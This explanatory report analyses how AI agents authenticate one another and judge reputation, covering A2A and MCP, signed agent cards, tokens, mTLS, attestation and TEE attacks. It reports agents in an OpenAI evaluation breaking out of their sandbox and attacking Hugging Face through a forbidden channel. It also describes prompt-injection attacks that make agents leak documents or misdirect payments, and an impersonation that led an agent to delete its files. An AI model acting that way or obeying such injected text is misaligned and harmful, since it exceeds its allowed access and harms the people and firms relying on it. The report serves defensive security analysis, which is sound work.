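# Weaknesses of authentication and reputation tracking in multi-agent AI systems

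## What one AI agent needs to know before it relies on another

AI agents use authentication and reputation tracking, among other methods, to choose which other agents to deal with. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, picks the actions. It searches, calls software tools, writes to other programs or sends payments, with some independence from the person who started it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes "limited human supervision" in its definition. Limited supervision causes the problem, because a person who checked every step could also decide which agents to deal with.

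An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. A relying party is an agent or service that has to decide whether to accept another agent's request, claim or work. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that coordinate by exchanging messages. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) adds that these agents share memory and have delegated authority over tools. In some systems the agents are equals, and in others one agent divides a job among the rest. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), points out that a faulty result from one agent can spread through either kind of system. An operator who built all the agents can at least read their code and logs, but when the agents come from different operators, nobody can read all the code and logs.

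### The two protocols

Programs from different makers need an agreed format to exchange anything. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, is an open standard that links an AI application to outside systems such as files, databases, calculators and search engines. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Often an agent takes on a job through A2A and uses MCP to reach the tools it needs.

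*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces A2A to four objects. The agent card is a small public file at a fixed address on the agent's website. It lists the agent's name and skills, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with its own number and a current state, such as "working" or "completed". Messages carry the text and data that the two sides exchange about the task, and an artifact is what the task produces. The designers assumed that the other agent is opaque, meaning that the client never sees its model, tools, memory or plan.

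Neither the Model Context Protocol (MCP) nor A2A establishes which agents can be relied on. MCP's *Authorization* (2025) makes permission checks optional. Developers who include them use OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the six changes to these checks in the July 2026 revision as clarifications of long-established practice. The 2025 A2A documentation also leaves authentication to ordinary web mechanisms, and A2A messages contain no information about who sent them.

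### A forty-dollar translation

A manufacturing firm's purchasing agent needs an English version of a confidential supply contract. It finds a translation agent that neither it nor anyone at the firm has dealt with before. The purchasing agent reads the translation agent's agent card, sends the contract in a message, watches the task's status go from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", collects the translation as an artifact and pays $40.

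Much of this happens outside A2A. As Ghumare notes, A2A has no standard registry of agents, so the purchasing agent has to find the card through some catalogue or a web address it already has. The skills on the card are names, tags and examples with no fixed meaning, so the purchasing agent's own model has to guess whether "legal translation" covers this contract. Payment runs on a separate protocol. Between "working" and "completed", the translation agent may pass the contract to a third agent or keep a copy, and the task's states would not show it.

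Booth and colleagues confine NIST's proposed project to agents inside an enterprise, where the operator has more control and visibility. They leave the hard case, external agents from untrusted sources, for possible later work.

The purchasing agent has four questions about the translation agent: who is it, what is it allowed to do, will it do the work honestly, and is it behaving properly now? The translation agent has similar questions about the purchasing agent because it does the work before receiving the $40, but the firm has more to lose.

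### Who is this, and what may it do?

Authentication means checking that a party is the one its identifier names. An identifier is a label that belongs to a single entity in a given context and is never reassigned. To authenticate, the party presents a credential, which is data, such as a key, token or certificate, that shows who it is or what it may do. The glossary in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025), which was written for human account holders, defines authentication more narrowly, as proof that a claimant possesses and controls something bound to an account, like a password or a cryptographic key. This definition carries over to agents fairly well, although a program, unlike a person, can be copied onto a second server.

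In the example, the translation agent's operator can sign the agent card. The operator puts the file into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and the spacing removed, and uses a secret key to compute a signature over it. The purchasing agent fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the card's contents since it was signed. This stops an attacker from copying a respected agent's card and changing only the address to which clients send their work. With a valid signature, the firm can be certain which company's agent it is dealing with, but it still doesn't know whether that company is any good. AGNTCY builds an identity service for agents and so has reason to promote the method, but its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) states that verifying an agent's badge establishes where the badge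 came from, and that whether to trust the organisation that issued it is a separate decision.

Authorization is deciding which actions an identified party may take. The definition on NIST's *authorization* page that suits agents best is "verifying that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity". An agent often gets its authority by delegation, which means that a person or another agent passes authority to it. The firm has delegated to its purchasing agent the power to spend small sums. The purchasing agent would in turn delegate to the translation agent only the power to read one contract for one job.

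That last permission is hard to express. AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which covers what an agent may do in general, from task-bound authority, which covers one piece of work and ends with it. Current systems can enforce standing authority. But an A2A task has no field that names the work, and the receiving agent infers what the client wants from free text. An agent can pause a task to ask for permission, but the protocol leaves undefined, by design, what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. An instruction such as "Translate this and keep no copy" is therefore sent as free text, and no machine along the way can check whether the translation agent complies.

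### Will it do the work honestly, and is it behaving now?

The purchasing agent would judge honesty by reputation, an estimate of future conduct computed from records or ratings of past conduct. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for open networks of agents without a central platform, in which past conduct is checked at the same point as identity, before the two sides negotiate. A reputation can reflect only what somebody noticed, though. Earlier customers could judge whether Quickword's translations were accurate, but hardly any of them could have seen whether it kept their documents. A long list of satisfied customers is therefore weak evidence on the point that worries the firm most.

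Behavioural analysis means judging an agent by its current actions and messages, regardless of its credentials or record. The argument for it is that an agent can use the same permission for good or bad ends. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which could summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links. Similarly, the translation agent must read the contract to translate it, and that access is enough to let it leak the contents.

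Shi and colleagues go further and argue that no checker can decide in advance, for every agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. If such a checker existed, one could build an agent that ignores all outside instructions, runs any chosen computer program, and deletes the file system, which is forbidden, if and only if the program finishes. The checker's verdict on this agent would reveal whether the program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

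The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that fixed permissions are structurally unable to govern agents. It shows that no checker can be right about every possible agent, but one could still be right about a particular simple agent. An operator who never grants the power to delete files also doesn't need to predict whether an agent will try, because the attempt will fail. The theorem does apply to powers that an agent must have to do its job, like reading the contract, and somebody has to watch how the agent uses those, even when there is no attacker. In a recent OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that AGNTCY recounts, agents legitimately assigned to solve a security benchmark broke out of their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of anything that would help them finish.

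An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour in the middle of a job through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which is which. An attacker could hide an instruction in the contract for the translation agent to send the document to an outside address. Instructions for the purchasing agent to prefer this seller, or to pay twice, could be placed in a skill description on an agent card or in the finished translation. An agent that follows such instructions still has its own key and good record, so checking them would not reveal the change.

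### Trust and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean two different things, and the difference affects what these checks can deliver. Here, trust is the relying party's decision to accept a risk, while trustworthiness is how likely the other party is to do what the relying party counts on. A relying party can trust an untrustworthy agent and be cheated, or refuse a trustworthy one.

A sensible firm would trust an agent to translate a public brochure but perhaps not a contract, even if the agent is equally trustworthy in both deals. In an invented example, the agent charges $40 and a human translator charges $300, so the agent saves the firm $260. If the only risk with the contract is a leak that would cost $50,000, using the agent makes sense only when the probability of a leak is below 260 divided by 50,000, or about half of one percent. With the brochure, the worst outcome is a useless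 text, after which the firm has to pay the human $300 anyway. The expected cost of using the agent is then $40 plus $300 times the chance of failure, which stays below $300 even if the agent fails in 86 cases out of 100.

Shi and colleagues use the word in a third way, for a system's running confidence in an agent's state and in the sources of its data. They would let an action go ahead when

T / R ≥ θ

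where T multiplies a score for the soundness of the agent's information by a score for its intentions, R measures the damage the action could do, and θ is a safety margin. Well above the margin the agent acts alone, in a middle band a person decides, and below that the system blocks the action. The formula rightly demands more confidence for a bigger risk. But somebody has to supply the scores, and the information and intentions of a stranger's agent are exactly what A2A hides. The rule suits an operator watching its own agent better than a firm sizing up Quickword.

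### What "basic" checks consist of

Basic authentication here means relying on only a shared key or a name. The usual shared key is an API key, which the client gets from the service in advance and sends with each request. It is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for anyone who holds it, including a thief with a copy. A name is weaker still, because the provider's name on an unsigned agent card is just text that the card's author typed in.

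The simplest reputation score is an average rating. Suppose fifty customers have rated the translation agent. Forty-nine gave it five stars for two-dollar jobs on public web pages, and one gave it a single star because that customer's confidential contract leaked. The average is 4.92. The one rating relevant to the firm's decision barely affects this average, which also doesn't show who the customers were.

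### What each check needs from the others

A record of past conduct has to be tied to an identifier that lasts, but the firm doesn't need a legal name. A pseudonymous identifier would be enough. NIST describes this as a meaningless but unique label that reveals nothing about its holder but lets a relying party link several dealings with the same one. If Quickword can drop its label after a leak and come back under a new one, or run a hundred labels that rate each other (a Sybil attack), the record no longer measures its conduct. A label may also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with an agent whose operator replaces its code.

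Behavioural analysis depends on identity a little less. A monitor that detects the translation agent requesting files it has no use for can cut the connection without knowing whose agent it is. Any later response, such as withholding the $40, warning other firms or lowering a rating, requires the firm to establish who was responsible. This is difficult when the work passes through several parties. A2A messages in the 2025 design carry no identity, so a saved copy of the conversation shows who sent what only if someone also kept the connection records. Each layer that a request crosses also keeps its own separate logs, which Ghumare says developers complain about. Booth and colleagues say their project might explore linking actions to a particular agent's identity.

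If authentication fails, the other checks therefore become unreliable too. Someone who steals the translation agent's key also takes over its good record, and whatever the thief does next counts against Quickword.

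## Authentication and the ways it is broken

How hard it is to impersonate an agent depends on how its identity is checked. An attacker can pass the weakest checks by typing a name, but to pass the strongest, they must break into the machine the agent runs on or the system that builds its software.

### A name in a message

An agent that identifies its owner only by name can be fooled by anyone who uses that name. *Agents of Chaos* (Natalie Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by researchers on agents that had email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. One attacker changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. In a shared channel, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to obey him. When he tried again in a new private channel, the agent followed his orders and deleted its own files.

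Discord lets people choose their display names, but each account also has a number that its user can't change. The agent had access to this number but relied on the display name.

### A shared key

When an agent sends an API key, the service compares it with the one on file, and a match proves only that the sender somehow obtained the key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity practices for agents, points out that such keys also tend to give access to the whole service, with no way to limit an agent to one part of it.

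An attacker needs only a copy of a key to use it, and there are usually several copies. NIST mentions configuration files, markdown files and logs, where keys are often left unprotected. Agents make this worse because they read such files as they work and can send the contents elsewhere. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, describes a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs. A malicious tool server got two AI applications, Claude Desktop and Cursor, to reveal configuration files and SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines.

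Attackers can also steal an agent's credential from the service that keeps a copy of it. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and write the whole database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database contained about 1.5 million agents' API keys, and anyone with one of these keys could post as the agent it belonged to.

The security company AppOmni reported a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) in software from ServiceNow, which large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. An outside chat service could connect to ServiceNow's assistant with a secret that was identical for every customer. The software then accepted the user's email address as proof of identity. An attacker with the secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator and give orders to the organisation's AI agents, without a password or a second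 login step.

The OpenID Foundation wants everyone to treat API keys as obsolete. But in March 2026 it noted that most companies selling access to language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access. An operator who wants to keep these keys away from its agents has to route their requests through a gateway that holds the key.

### A bearer token

With a bearer token, a separate server handles the login. The agent proves its identity to this server and receives a signed token that lists the permissions granted, the service they apply to and an expiry time. The service checks the signature, the expiry time and whether it is the intended recipient. Passing these checks shows that a server the service relies on granted the permissions and that nobody has altered them.

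A service that accepts a bearer token cannot verify that the agent presenting it is the one that received it, so a thief with a copy passes every check. The token is still an improvement on an API key because it limits what the thief can do and for how long. If the token works at only one service, a malicious tool that receives it from an agent also cannot use it elsewhere.

These benefits depend on the settings. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents to use. Anyone who copies a new token can use it for the full four months unless someone notices and revokes it. The Foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations.

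### A signed challenge

An agent with a key pair can authenticate without sending the relying party a secret that could be stolen. The agent keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. The relying party sends a fresh random number, the agent signs it with the private key, and the relying party checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who records this exchange cannot reuse it later because the number will be different. This check, called proof of possession, shows that somebody with the private key answered just now.

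An attacker can impersonate an agent by stealing its private key, but it is easier to trick the agent into signing a challenge meant for the attacker. Suppose a purchasing agent, P, is dealing with a dishonest seller's agent, M, and M wants to pass for P at a bank's agent, B. M contacts B under P's name, and B sends M a random number to sign. M sends the same number to P as though it were M's own challenge. P signs it, M passes the signature to B, and B accepts M as P. The attack works because P's signature doesn't cover the name of the intended recipient. If P signs the number together with the name "M", B will see the wrong name and reject the signature.

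### Lowe's attack

A similar omission went unnoticed for seventeen years in one of the best-known protocols in the field. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the protocol in 1978, and Gavin Lowe broke it in *An Attack on the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Authentication Protocol* (1995). The protocol uses encryption rather than signatures. Anyone can encrypt a message with P's public key, but only P can decrypt it. Below, "{…} for P" means a message encrypted with P's public key. P chooses a fresh random number, N1, and B chooses another, N2. Apart from the steps in which P and B look up each other's public keys, the protocol has three messages.

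1. P → B: {N1, P} for B
2. B → P: {N1, N2} for P
3. P → B: {N2} for B

Only B can read N1 in the first message, so when N1 comes back in the second, P concludes that B is there. Only P can read N2 in the second message, so when N2 comes back in the third, B concludes that P is there. P and B now share two secret numbers, which they could use to make a key for the rest of their conversation.

The attack begins when P starts an ordinary exchange with M.

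1. P → M: {N1, P} for M. M decrypts this, as it is entitled to, and learns N1.
2. M → B: {N1, P} for B. M has encrypted the same contents again, this time for B, and poses as P.
3. B → M: {N1, N2} for P. B intends this for P. M can't read it.
4. M → P: {N1, N2} for P. M forwards the message untouched. P finds N1 inside, as it expected from M.
5. P → M: {N2} for M. P finishes its exchange with M, and M learns N2.
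6. M → B: {N2} for B. B finishes too and takes M for P.

B now believes it is talking to P, and it holds a secret that only P should share with it, but M has the secret as well. If B is a bank, M can order a transfer out of P's account. M did this without breaking any encryption or stealing a key. P followed the rules throughout, and the attack was possible because P contacted M.

Lowe's repair adds B's name to the second message, which becomes {N1, N2, B}, encrypted for P. When M forwards this message in step 4, P decrypts it, finds B's name where M's should be, and stops. M can't change the name because it can't decrypt the message. It could write a new message with its own name and an invented number in place of N2, but P would then send back the invented number, which B would reject. In a 1996 follow-up paper, Lowe used a program to search small runs of the protocol for attacks. The program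 found this attack on the original version and none on the repaired one.

The attack works only if the victim voluntarily contacts a dishonest participant. This is ordinary for a purchasing agent that looks for sellers in public catalogues.

### Mutual TLS and DPoP

Developers rarely need to design such an exchange themselves, because Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects ordinary web connections, already includes one. The server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a certain name. The server then signs a digest of everything the two sides have exchanged so far. On most websites only the server does this, but in mutual TLS (mTLS) the client does too. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the client's signature covers the server's certificate and fresh random numbers from both sides, so M can't reuse P's signature in a connection with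 B.

To pass the certificate check as P, an attacker must steal P's private key or trick a certificate authority into vouching for the wrong key. An attacker can sometimes avoid the check, because many companies end the TLS connection at a gateway, which passes the caller's name to the agent behind it in a line of text. Anyone who can reach that agent without going through the gateway can write the line themselves, and the agent will accept the name. The OpenID Foundation reports that systems with several agents often rely on transport security alone and don't carry the identity in the messages, so an attacker who takes over one agent in a chain can impersonate others.

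Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a bearer token to a key held by the agent. When the agent asks for a token, it also sends a public key, and the login server writes the key's fingerprint into the token. With every later request, the agent sends a short signed note containing the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a one-off number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the note's signature and that the key matches the fingerprint in the token. It refuses notes that it has seen before or that give another address. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key.

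However, the note doesn't cover the body of the request. An attacker who controls the gateway where TLS ends could change the amount of money in P's request, and the note would still be valid. Some systems therefore also require the sender to sign the whole message.

The protection that mTLS and DPoP provide depends on where the private key is stored. If it is in a file next to the token, a thief will take both. The OpenID Foundation recommends keeping keys in protected hardware, which signs on request without releasing the key. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can still get signatures from the hardware, but only while that control lasts.

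### Workload certificates

When a developer copies a private key to an agent, further copies tend to stay behind. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), a standard for giving identities to running programs, or workloads, removes the need for this copying. SPIRE is the software that usually implements it. When a program starts and requests an identity, SPIRE uses the operating system or the cluster to identify the account the program is running under, checks it against a list of rules, and issues a short-lived certificate without requiring a password. The program can use this certificate for mTLS and gets a new one before it expires.

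Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes how the company is building this into Kagenti, its software for managing agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. An agent's identity in Kagenti consists of the organisation's domain, a section of the cluster and a service account. Only a program running under the expected account may publish a given agent card. At start-up, a helper program fetches the certificate and signs the card with the matching key, and Kagenti checks that the card matches the account. In audit mode, Kagenti logs a mismatch but still accepts the card. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the agent's network traffic.

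The certificate proves that the organisation's own infrastructure started this program under this account. An attacker has to subvert that infrastructure or get a program to run under the right account. Red Hat illustrates the second route with an attacker who breaks into the automated pipeline that builds and releases the software. The attacker can then slip an altered card into a genuine agent, which signs that card with its genuine key, and every check passes.

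Red Hat is looking into a second signature for this case, which the pipeline would add when it builds the card. Red Hat says an attacker would then need to compromise both the running identity and the pipeline. That is true of an attacker who starts from outside, but in Red Hat's example the pipeline is already compromised and could well add a valid second signature too. The signature would mostly help against changes made after the build. As of May 2026, Red Hat was also still planning fine-grained rules, enforced through mTLS, about which agents may call which.

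### What A2A requires of agent cards

Agents from different companies usually have no common infrastructure to verify their identities, so they rely more on the agent card. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, says version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards "for cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare, writing for the same foundation, says more cautiously that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity.

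A valid signature on an agent's card does not by itself prove who issued the card, because the signature can come with a web address from which the client may fetch the public key. An attacker can write a card in the name of a respected translation company, sign it with their own key and give their own address. The signature will verify, so the client is safe only if it already knew which keys or addresses belong to that company. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, says that operators need a policy covering which issuers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when someone revokes a key.

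The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol doesn't require anyone to sign agent cards. According to the vendor's guide, cards *may* carry a signature, and clients *should* verify one that is present. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses these words as internet standards usually do, so "may" leaves the choice open and "should" allows exceptions for good reason. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verifying are separate options that a developer has to switch on, according to its *Card Signing* documentation.

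If a client checks signatures only "when present", an attacker who can replace a card can get the fake accepted by deleting the signature. Ghumare describes a Python toolkit whose verification function reports an error when the signature is missing or invalid. This prevents the attack for developers who use the function, but it also rejects every honest agent that doesn't sign its card.

### What operators do in practice

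Most of the mechanisms above are years old. NIST's post argues that early agent deployments are repeating mistakes that security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. Besides long-lived keys, it describes people sharing their logins with agents and running agents under their own accounts. The post draws on public comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and on conversations with companies in the field.

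When an agent uses a person's login, the logs attribute its actions to that person. The OpenID Foundation's members report that AI assistants at some private equity firms read confidential merger documents under a partner's login, and that some insurers' agents decide claims under a human adjuster's login. If one of those decisions turns out to be fraudulent, the records can't show whether the adjuster or the agent made it. Sharing an account also makes it harder for security systems to detect unusual activity, because the combined behavior of an agent and a person doesn't resemble that of one person.

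An agent on someone's laptop often doesn't need its own login, because it runs under the user's account, with access to the user's files and open browser sessions. NIST acknowledges that this is convenient and that many developers prefer it, but recommends confining such agents, for instance in a sandbox, where they can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

Asking the user to approve each step is a poor substitute. NIST compares it with a known attack on two-step logins, in which the attacker triggers approval requests until the victim taps "yes" to make them stop. An agent that sends many requests can lead the user into the same habit without any attacker. MCP also has a function for asking the user for more information. Its guidance is not to request sensitive data this way, but a request for a password would work, and the agent could then log in as the user.

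NIST's post gives no figures for these problems, and the OpenID Foundation's cases come from members who work with identity systems, some at companies that sell them. Their accounts are good evidence that these problems occur in firms that should know better, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### A test of three protocols

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three protocols on fourteen weaknesses in authentication, permissions, confidentiality, tampering and availability. The protocols were A2A, CORAL, which lets agents form teams and pay each other through a blockchain, and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which IBM's project had merged into A2A a few months earlier.

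The three verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. For CORAL, the team attacked the official server software. For ACP, they attacked their own simulation, which they set to check only some of the signatures because they considered this common in practice. They did not attack any A2A system, but judged the protocol from the literature, relying largely on their own earlier paper about it.

Each CORAL session has an identifying number and a secret key, and an agent is supposed to need both to open a connection and receive the session's messages. In all 50 trials, the server accepted a client with the right session number and a wrong key. It also accepted clients using invented agent names. It logged that these names weren't on the session's list of members but left the connections open. One trial would have been enough to show that the check is missing, since the same code will do the same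 thing each time. In effect, the session number was an unintended bearer credential, since anyone who had it could connect.

A2A's specification forbids the equivalent mistake: a server listing tasks must return only those visible to the authenticated client. Ghumare adds that knowing a task's number should not be enough to read it. Specifying a protection doesn't guarantee that it works, as with the secret key in CORAL's design.

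CORAL did better against forged and repeated messages. The server rejected all of them because they didn't come from an open connection. But Louck and colleagues sent these forgeries from outside and didn't try to intercept live traffic. An attacker who first used the wrong key to get a connection might then be able to send messages over it. They leave testing this combination to future work, so CORAL's good result on tampering is provisional.

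In the ACP simulation, altered and repeated messages got through, and the attackers extracted fictitious passport numbers. The server skipped signature checks, so its failure to catch the alterations is unsurprising. The experiment shows how much damage can result when an optional check is turned off, but not how many real operators leave it off.

Louck and colleagues also give each protocol an exposure score, which is the number of confirmed weaknesses plus half the number of partial ones. A2A gets 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. These scores are not a sound basis for choosing a protocol. All twelve of A2A's "confirmed" weaknesses come from reading rather than testing. CORAL's score doesn't match the detailed results, because the summary counts four partial weaknesses while the detailed table has none and lists seven as untested. A2A has also changed since it was scored, although version 1.0 still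 doesn't require signed cards.

### Would strong authentication have stopped these failures?

Existing methods largely solve the problems of stolen tokens and agents that use a person's login at work, but people don't use them. Short-lived tokens tied to a key would make most leaked copies useless, and a separate identity for each agent would make it clear again from the logs who did what. NIST argues that today's identity standards are the foundation for agents, but concedes that they will need to evolve.

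An agent needs its own identity even when stronger keys are used. If an agent runs under a user's account and can use the user's private key, its signatures are valid, and both mTLS and DPoP would identify it as the user. Separate identities are also hard to get for consumers' agents. NIST says that an online shop may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent, and that work on agent credentials bound to a user's identity is at an early stage.

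Key pairs would have partly protected Moltbook's agents. The database would have contained only their public keys, and reading those would not have helped an attacker. But outsiders could also write to the database, so they could have replaced an agent's public key with their own or changed its posts directly.

In the remaining cases, strong authentication was at least partly in place. ServiceNow's customers could require a second login step, but the flaw let an attacker bypass it. Discord identified the account behind each message, but the agent relied on the display name. CORAL issued a secret key that its server didn't check, so a better key would not have helped. These systems needed ordinary code at every entrance that compares the right field every time and refuses access when the comparison fails. The OpenID Foundation similarly asks developers to put such fixed checks ahead of instructions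 to a language model, and to refuse a connection when verification fails rather than fall back on an old key or a manual list.

The reply is about half right. Better credentials would have prevented much of the theft, but several of the impersonations happened because the software didn't check, or checked the wrong thing. Red Hat's compromised pipeline is a different case, because the agent has its own key and the relying party checks it correctly, yet what the agent publishes is still the attacker's work.

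## What a verified identity says about a program that can be copied and changed

Even when an agent's signature and certificate are valid, the relying party doesn't know which program used the key, or whether it is the same program as yesterday.

### What an agent's identifier could name

Suppose the purchasing firm was happy with the translation agent Quickword in March and wants to hire it again in June. What has to be the same in June for the good experience in March to count? It could be the operator, the key, or the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. It could also be the operator's instructions to the model, the tools the agent can call, the notes it keeps in memory, or one running instance, meaning a single copy of the program in the middle of its work. The firm wouldn't have to ask this about a human translator, but an agent's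 operator can change each of these parts separately.

Five hard cases show how the candidates come apart.

| Case | Operator | Key | Model weights | Running instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copied a thousand times | Same | Same, if copied too | Same | A thousand |
| Two copies that diverge | Same | Same, if copied too | Same | Two |
| A model replaced overnight | Same | Same | New | Usually new |
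| An account sold to a new operator | New | Same | Same | Can be the same |
| One operator behind two apparent strangers | Same | Two | Same or different | Two |

If one operator runs a thousand copies of an agent, a customer who wants a refund can treat them all as one seller. Spending limits are harder to apply because the bank must decide what counts as one agent. With a limit of $100 a day per agent, the copies can spend $100,000 a day between them if the bank counts running instances, but only $100 if it counts operators. Workload certificates may not let the bank tell the copies apart, because copies that run under the same service account can share a name.

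One copy of Quickword reads a contract with a hidden instruction and saves the instruction to its memory, while the other copy never sees it. Both have the same key and the same weights, but only one is dangerous. The OpenID Foundation points out that agents with the same model but different contexts can behave fundamentally differently, and that no standard mechanism represents the difference. An attacker can exploit this by reusing a trusted identity in a context that nobody has vetted. Agents in a single test also diverged in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, about 1,200 agents set up a forbidden communication channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An identifier that named only OpenAI would not have distinguished those 700 from the rest.

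When Quickword's operator switches to a cheaper model, the key, the name and the signed agent card all remain valid. According to Biometric Update, the Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that works on digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorization levels stay the same. This can matter even if the new model is no worse. A customer may have approved an agent when it could only read documents, and the agent may since have gained a tool for sending them. Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) lists changes to models, memory, tools and access rights as possible causes. It compiles risks without estimating how likely they are, so it is not evidence of how often agents drift.

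When an account is sold, the buyer gets the key, so every signature still verifies, and the weights stay the same. Only an identifier tied to the operator would reveal the sale, and only if somebody rechecks who controls the account. Even that check fails if the buyer takes over the whole company, because the legal name doesn't change.

The firm hires a second agent to check Quickword's translation, without knowing that Quickword's operator also runs that agent. Authentication can show that the two agents have different keys, but not that different people hold them. Identifiers that the agents choose for themselves can't settle this either, so someone the firm already relies on has to check who the operators are.

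The right identifier depends on what the firm wants to use it for. To recover money, the firm needs to identify the operator. To cut off a hijacked copy, it needs to identify the running instance, and to predict the quality of the next translation, it needs to identify at least the model, the instructions and the tools. Zhang and colleagues, in their design for open agent networks, propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain record for accountability. This would reveal a change of code that a key alone would not. But the weights and instructions would have to count as code, and somebody would have to renew the link after every legitimate update.

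### How attestation works

To link a key to a particular program, the relying party needs evidence that the operator can't simply make up. Attestation provides signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

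1. When the program starts, the hardware measures it. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone changes a single bit of the software. The measurement can include the file of model weights.
2. The relying party sends a fresh random number, as in any signed challenge.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the number with an attestation key. The key is inside the processor, and the manufacturer vouches for it with a certificate.
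4. The relying party checks the signature, the certificate and the number, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

A dishonest operator could still forward the random number to a genuine machine and pass on its answer, much as M did in Lowe's attack. To prevent this, the measured program creates its own key pair inside the TEE, and the hardware includes the public key in what it signs. The relying party then accepts only a connection protected by that key.

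In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows a model down. They ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor, with and without the TEE. With 64 requests at once, the TEE reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by about 15%. A busy provider would hardly notice the slowdown, at least with a model this small.

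The fourth step is harder because somebody has to publish the expected value. Cai and colleagues conclude that attestation needs open-source software and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of models. If a company keeps its weights secret, outsiders can't check what its hash stands for. They can still detect an overnight replacement by comparing the hash with last month's.

### What attestation leaves open

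A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show how it will act. If an auditor has tested a specific set of weights and instructions, a matching hash means that the results apply to the program now running. Those results may not apply once the agent has read a malicious contract. In the case above, both copies of Quickword would have the same start-up measurement, because the hidden instruction arrived later, as data.

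Each update also changes the hash. A relying party can refuse the new version until somebody reviews it, which may block an urgent security fix. Or it can accept any version the operator has signed, but then attestation only confirms that the operator is running its own software, which could be a version with a cheaper model. Public logs of versions would help investigators afterwards, but the relying party couldn't use them to judge in advance whether a new version is any good.

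The hardware itself has also been vulnerable. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD processors. These processors encrypt data in memory deterministically, according to SC Media, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted output. The attacker puts a device between the processor and the memory, records the traffic and uses the repetitions to work out secret keys. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to CyberInsider. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trusted. With such a key, the attacker can sign any measurement. They can also get around Nvidia's protections and run AI workloads without a TEE, according to SecurityWeek.

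TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted systems with the older DDR4. SC Media says neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

The usual defence is that the attacker needs physical access to the machine. This reassures a company that rents a server and worries about other customers or remote hackers, but it is much less reassuring to a relying party that wants to check the operator, because an operator with its own servers has that access. Attestation is stronger evidence if the agent runs at a large cloud company that has no stake in the deal. Even there, some attacks need only software. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists one from 2023 called CacheWarp, which defeated the integrity protection in AMD's TEE.

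### Can a customer detect a swapped model?

Many operators don't run a model themselves but send requests to another company's API and pay by the token. Attestation of the agent's own machine then covers the agent's code but not the model, which the provider may replace without telling the operator. The provider can save money by using an older or smaller model, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights with less precision.

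Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and tests whether the two sets of responses could come from the same source. One way to measure the similarity of two responses is to count the positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

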